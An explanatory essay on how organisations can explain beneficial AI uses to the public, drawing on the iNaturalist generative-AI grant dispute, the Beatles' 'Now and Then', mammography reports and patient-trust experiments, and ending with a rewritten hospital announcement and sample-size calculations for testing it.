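iNaturalist is a non-profit website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and help one another identify them. Since 2017 its machine-learning software has suggested species from the photographs, under the name "computer vision". On 10 June 2025 the organisation announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to develop generative AI tools. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* explains that the planned tool would tell users why the software had suggested a species and how to distinguish it from similar ones, apparently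 by summarising comments that members had written.

Users objected in large numbers, and some said they would delete their accounts. They worried about the energy and water that generative AI uses, about made-up descriptions, and about the site devaluing the work of expert taxonomists. Many also distrusted Google.

A similar plan had a friendlier reception a year earlier. Loarie (2024), a post by iNaturalist's director Scott Loarie, described language models that would explain the software's suggestions, and early comments included "Exciting!" The 2025 plan had a grant from Google, and its announcement used the term "generative AI". Hostility to such tools may also have grown over that year, so the comparison can't show which of these factors mattered most.

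One user in *What is this*, the long discussion on iNaturalist's forum, thought the critics were inconsistent, because the site had used AI trained on their data for years. Some critics had considered this, including an artist who wrote, "I'm not fundamentally opposed to all AI, just generative". Another user had asked two language models to describe a rare crayfish, and both gave confident, detailed and wrong answers. The difference between generative AI and AI that suggests a species was relevant to that complaint, because a beginner can compare a suggested species with photographs of it, but would struggle to check a written description of a crayfish that few people have seen.

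iNaturalist apologised for its poor communication. It said that Google would get no special access to users' data, and that it would drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or had "outsized environmental impacts". Loarie also promised not to unleash "AI generated slop" on the site. But he confirmed in *What is this* that the grant required a demonstration, which would probably use a language model. To one user in *What is this*, the contradictions between the blog and the forum made it hard to trust anything the staff said about the project. A three-hour meeting worked better. According to a summary in *What is this*, the user who had led the opposition came out of it reassured and told the others.

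In October 2025 iNaturalist explained that its planned demonstration would be separate from the rest of the site and summarise only comments that members had volunteered. Some users who replied liked the links from each summary to the original comments, one thought the example summary was weak, and another wrote "please just stop with the ai". The demonstration went online in December, with summaries for about 150 species based on comments from 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members. iNaturalist also named the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published estimates of the energy, carbon and water used. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, a user asked why the site couldn't simply show the experts' comments as written.

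The staff eventually did roughly that. In early 2026 a staff post in *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* announced a search tool that would work "without summarizing or altering" the experts' remarks. iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* introduced it in June 2026. Members nominate useful remarks and vote on them. No AI selects the remarks, though the staff may later try a model that helps with sorting. The first complaints were mostly about which remarks people could nominate.

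Users seemed less hostile once iNaturalist had explained its plan in detail, but they most welcomed a different product. That may have had a downside, because forum regulars are a small fraction of the site's 3.7 million users, and beginners who would have liked a short summary had less say than experts. Even so, an organisation that depends on volunteers would be wise to consult them before it accepts funding for such a project.

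### The Beatles' "Now and Then"

In June 2023 Paul McCartney said that AI had helped to make a last Beatles record. MusicRadar reports that some fans assumed software had imitated John Lennon's voice. Their guess was reasonable, because a song that imitated the singers Drake and The Weeknd had spread widely online two months earlier. McCartney clarified that "nothing has been artificially or synthetically created" (Los Angeles Times, 2023) and explained that the band had cleaned up existing recordings. By the song's release in November, Fortune (2023) could report specifically that machine learning had isolated Lennon's voice on an old cassette.

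The song reached number one in Britain and later won a Grammy. A new Beatles song would probably have sold well anyway, so this doesn't prove that the explanation worked. But fans learned from the first announcement only that the band had used AI, and had to guess what it had done to Lennon's voice. A museum that restores a wax-cylinder recording could avoid this problem by saying in the first sentence of its announcement that software removed the noise and added no words.

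### Mammograms with an AI result

UT Southwestern surveyed 924 patients at two Texas hospitals and found that 71.5% supported using AI to read mammograms, the X-rays used to check for breast cancer. RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* (2025) describes such support as cautious.

A hospital also has to decide what to write when the software and the radiologist disagree. In 2026, Pesapane and colleagues studied this with a randomised survey about imagined mammogram reports. According to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, trust fell when the AI result contradicted the radiologist's. EMJ recommends explaining the AI's role and limits in the report. Real patients may react more strongly than people imagining a scan, but a survey can help a hospital find bad wording before patients read it.

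A woman who reads only "AI: suspicious; radiologist: normal" can't tell how often the software marks healthy women, and she may think that her doctor has missed a tumour. In an invented example, 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks 5 of them along with 50 healthy women. Then 50 of the 55 women it marks, or 91%, don't have cancer. Her report could add how often the software marks healthy tissue and why the radiologist thinks her tissue is healthy. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 90.5% of 222 patients wanted doctors to explain such disagreements.

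### What to say and how well the evidence supports it

The table sets out the main choices. "Experiment" means researchers randomly varied something close to what the advice recommends, and "judgement" means the advice is inferred from cases, surveys or common sense.

| Choice | Advice | Basis | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Describe the job, then say that it is AI | Experiment for describing the job; judgement for the order | Readers may think "AI" came too late |
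| Quality | Give the error rates with and without the system | Experiment for reporting performance; judgement for the format | Test results may not hold in daily use |
| Limits | Correct the mistakes that readers are likely to make | Judgement | An upgrade may make the statement false |
| Speaker | Choose the professional who uses the system | Judgement | The speaker may lose trust too |
| Owner and data | Say who made it, who pays and where the data go | Judgement | People may distrust the company |
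| Checks | Name the outside body and the person in charge | Experiment | The person may not really check |
| Moral objections | Answer the principle and offer a way to refuse | Judgement | Refusing may mean worse care |

**Performance and checks.** The best evidence comes from medicine. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to pick one from each pair of imagined visits to have a rash diagnosed. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports the size of each effect.

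| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +33 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +25 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19 |
| A clinician oversees the AI | AI alone | +18 |
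| Training data represent the US population | No information about the data | +12 |
| Approval by the US medicines regulator | No approval | +11 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital group | No certification | +11 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +8 |

If these effects add up, an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician present gains 37 points, slightly more than the 33 for an outstanding AI on its own. A hospital that promotes the quality of its AI without mentioning the clinician therefore leaves out something that patients value about as much. But every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results show only which kind of AI visit people prefer. Some of them might have preferred a visit without AI.

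Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested information labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Their 340 patients compared pairs of labels and also judged labels one at a time, which is closer to real life. When patients judged single labels, mentioning regulatory approval multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to use the app by 1.73. If half of patients would otherwise have been willing to use the app, that would raise the share to 63%. High rather than low accuracy multiplied the odds by 1.59, and a doctor's oversight multiplied them by 1.47. A statement that the app improved on usual care made patients more accepting when they compared two labels, but had no clear effect on trust or intended use when they saw only one.

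Details about privacy mattered less in both tasks. The experiment compared asking patients before sharing their data with sharing it unless they object. Every label included some privacy details, so the result doesn't mean a hospital can leave them out.

Patients also want to know what mistakes would mean for them. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, one participant said she probably wouldn't trust a device that was less than 75% accurate, while others asked about false alarms and missed cases. They were right to ask, because if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that labels every mammogram healthy is 99.4% accurate but finds none of the cancers.

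Describing what the AI does can prevent confusion and may also reduce distrust. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on how readers responded to headlines once they learned that AI had only polished a journalist's article. Mentioning AI without showing what the patient gains seems to do harm. TechTarget's *Physician AI use damages patient trust, perceived competence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw fictitious advertisements for doctors and rated those who mentioned using AI as less competent and less trustworthy. Halsey (2025), in *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds*, adds that people were less willing to book an appointment even when the doctor used AI only for administration. A hospital can explain its software in a leaflet without using AI as a selling point.

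Explaining how a system works is more useful than saying "It's machine learning, not generative AI." Some excellent weather and protein models are generative, and many readers wouldn't know the difference. A weather service could say that its model learned from past weather, that it can't hold a conversation, and that forecasters compare its predictions with the actual weather every day. Some experimental evidence supports explaining how a system differs from others. Longoni and colleagues' participants expected fewer failures after reading that states' algorithms had little in common.

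*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases and social media items about language models in health. The coverage was generally positive, but it rarely explained that the models generate their answers and seldom covered the risks thoroughly. Readers of health news may therefore not know how a language model works or where it fails, so a communicator has to explain the system's limits. But a long list of denials can raise suspicions that nobody had. If a weather service announces that its forecasting system doesn't read people's messages, people will wonder why it said so. It is better to show ten people a draft, ask what they think the system does, and revise the draft to correct their misunderstandings.

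Showing that a tool is accurate does not answer objections about where people's data went. In 2015 a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, agreed to share identifiable records of 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind for an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries. *Artificial intelligence for good health* describes the criticism that followed over patients' consent, the amount of data and DeepMind's plan to keep it indefinitely. The app applied a fixed formula and used no machine learning, so explaining AI would not have addressed the criticism. Patients needed to know who would get their records, for what purpose and for how long.

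Bracic and colleagues' results also suggest that hospitals lose little by admitting that an AI's training data are unrepresentative. On average, people were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients than one that came with no information about its data. But the average may hide a stronger reaction among the patients whom the data leave out.

The natural person to explain a beneficial use of AI is the professional who uses the system and can overrule it, such as a radiologist, forecaster or curator, because some people trust the professional more than the technology. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey of 275 people, 16.4% had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare. One participant without much trust in it still trusted healthcare providers to choose ethical systems. In *Patient trust in AI-supported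 care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), epocrates advises that patients may be more comfortable if their clinician remains responsible for the final decision.

This is still a judgement, because none of these studies compared speakers. When Brodeur and colleagues varied the source of their environmental messages, it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist. The doctors' advertisements also suggest that a professional who speaks in favour of AI can lose some of the public's trust in her. She should at least be able to say truthfully that she checks the results. Patients would be right to feel misled if the leaflet promised oversight by a radiologist who has to approve 400 results an hour, which leaves her nine seconds for each.

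An executive from the supplier is usually a worse choice of spokesperson, because few people trust AI companies. AI scientists have a particular problem, because people expect their work to have unintended consequences. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead researcher Dror Walter recommends open and continuing assessment of how well AI regulation works. A hospital could apply this idea by publishing its software's errors twice a year. Brookings also recommends transparency and realistic expectations, but the experiment it describes didn't test messages of that kind.

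### Leaving out the word "AI"

In experiments with news and other writing, labeling a text as AI-made lowers its ratings by only about 2 to 4% of the scale. A museum may be tempted to avoid a similar drop by not telling visitors that AI made a transcript. But these experiments compare people who saw the label with people who didn't, so they don't measure how people react when they find out that the use of AI was hidden from them.

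Suppose a museum's approval would fall by three points if it disclosed its use of AI, and by 20 if visitors discovered that it had kept quiet. Keeping quiet would then lower approval more on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 15% (3 ÷ 20). The 20 is a guess, but a public body can't expect to keep its use of AI secret for long if its supplier publicly names its customers.

AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* describes a Dublin survey in which 96% of patients thought hospitals should tell them if AI was used. Radiologists are less certain. Of the 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should be told and able to consent, but five saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result, since patients aren't told about other image processing either.

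Few patients want a list of every program a hospital uses. A sensible rule is to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, or when it produces words, pictures or voices that they would otherwise think came from a person. Under that rule, a hospital should tell patients about AI software that looks for tumours, but it needn't mention the spellchecker it used on a leaflet.

The law may require disclosure of AI use. Lin and Zhang note in *Visible sources and invisible risks* that China makes service providers mark AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure. California requires clinics to say when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it.

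A label that says only that AI was used may satisfy the law and still mislead readers. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight social media posts about health, some with a red notice that the text was "detected as being generated by AI". The notice made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. The second effect may not occur elsewhere, since Altay and Gilardi found that their label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines. Neither label helped readers tell true from false. Visitors to the museum would learn more from a label that said "AI software transcribed this letter, and a curator corrected it against the original".

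### Answering a moral objection

If a patient says of a diagnostic AI that "it will miss something", she is making a factual objection, and error rates are a proper answer. If she says "a machine shouldn't tell me I have cancer", quoting error rates will make her feel that nobody listened. She needs to know who will give her the diagnosis, and if it will always be a doctor, telling her that may be enough.

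It isn't always obvious which kind of objection a person has. One way to find out is to ask, "What would need to change for you to be comfortable with this?" She might want fewer mistakes or a different owner, or she might say that no change would be enough. This works better than asking her to imagine flawless software, because she may not believe such software is possible.

Some moral objections should change the plan. For example, a museum might want to recreate a dead soldier's voice to read his letters aloud, and his granddaughter might object that he never agreed to it. Telling her how closely the voice matches old recordings would only make things worse. Hiring an actor instead would meet her objection at little cost to the museum.

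A hospital may have more to lose by giving way to objections, since other patients could benefit from the software. It can instead let individual patients refuse, as some iNaturalist users wanted to. For the choice to be real, refusing shouldn't mean a longer wait. If a doctor working alone is more likely to miss something, the hospital should tell the patient so once, without pressure. A weather service can't easily offer each citizen a separate forecast, so it can only explain its decision and accept that some people will still think it wrong. The evidence for this advice is indirect. Inbar and colleagues found that arguments addressing the moral objection could reduce opposition to GM food, but a patient in a clinic is in a very different position.

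### The objection that good uses are publicity

Loarie told iNaturalist's users that companies get nothing for such grants "except for some of the glow" of supporting good projects. A critic of the industry may object to that glow because a conservation charity's thanks can make generative AI look harmless, and the company can mention the charity the next time somebody asks about its data centres. This objection applies even if everything said about the useful system is true.

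A communicator can give chatbot companies less publicity by praising the result instead of the technology. A chatbot company could use "AI is transforming healthcare" in its advertisements, but it would have little use for "The software helped our doctors find 16 more broken bones." The hospital can also refuse any contract that lets the supplier use its name or edit its findings. If a reporter asks whether the project proves critics of AI wrong, the hospital can truthfully say that it proves nothing about chatbots in schools. Not promoting the software as "AI" also protects the hospital, because people who think of it that way may blame it for the next chatbot scandal.

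When people object to the source of a charity's money, no wording will answer the objection. The charity has to find another funder, or take the money and accept that some supporters will leave. One defender in the iNaturalist discussion asked whether a charity should also turn down a private donation from Google, and pointed out that many charities survive on money from people their supporters dislike. Public bodies that build their own systems have an easier time. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own machine-learning model into daily use in February 2025 and kept its physics-based model running alongside it.

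### Rewriting an announcement

An invented hospital has bought software that looks for broken bones. Its first draft is typical:

> Westbrook Hospital is launching an AI imaging tool for emergency care. The hospital developed it with a technology partner to provide faster, better diagnoses.

A patient can't tell from this whether a doctor will still look at her X-ray, who the partner is or what "smarter" means. A better version, with invented figures, would be:

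> From 1 March, AI software will check X-rays of wrists and ankles for breaks that a doctor could miss. A doctor will still look at every X-ray and decide on your treatment. The software learned from X-rays on which specialists had marked the breaks, and it doesn't check other parts of the body. We tested it on 2,000 old X-rays, 400 of which showed a break. Our doctors missed 40 breaks without the software and 24 with it. The software also marked 80 of the 1,600 X-rays that had no break, so a mark doesn't always mean a broken bone. Boneview Systems makes the software, and we pay £60,000 a year for it. Your X-rays stay on our computers, and the company can't use them. The national regulator has approved the software for this purpose. Dr Amina Shah, who runs our X-ray department, will publish the software's mistakes every six months. If you don't want us to use it, you can tell the person who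 takes your X-ray, and you won't have to wait longer.

The rewrite is about six times as long, so someone with a broken wrist may not read it all. The first paragraph could go on a poster and the rest in a leaflet.

### Testing the two versions

The hospital could compare the versions by giving each patient one at random and asking whether she would accept the software being used on her own X-ray. It shouldn't use one version in March and the other in April, because a news story in between could change the answers.

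The number of people it needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who accept the software after reading each version, a standard approximation is:

people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so if the versions were equally good, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so if the difference is as large as assumed, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

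| Acceptance with the old version | Acceptance with the new version | People needed per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 52% | about 9,790 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |

The hospital needs about 3,120 people in total to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. If its emergency department treats 300 patients a day and a third of them answer, collecting the responses will take about a month. A small museum with 200 visitors per version could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points, so the wording could still matter even if the museum found no difference.

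The two announcements differ in many ways, so the test would show which one works better but not why. To measure the effect of "AI" alone, the hospital could add a third version, identical to the rewrite except that it says "a computer system" instead of "an AI system", and test it on another 1,560 people. It should tell those people afterwards that the system is AI, then ask whether they feel misled. Their answers would help replace the guess about how much harm it does when people find out.

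The hospital should also ask readers who decides on the patient's treatment. If 40% answer correctly after reading the first draft and 80% after reading the rewrite, the formula gives a sample size of only about 20 people per version, but 50 would be safer because the formula is unreliable for small groups. Even a small museum could afford this test. If people understand the rewrite better but accept the software less, the hospital should keep the rewrite and find out what they dislike about the software.
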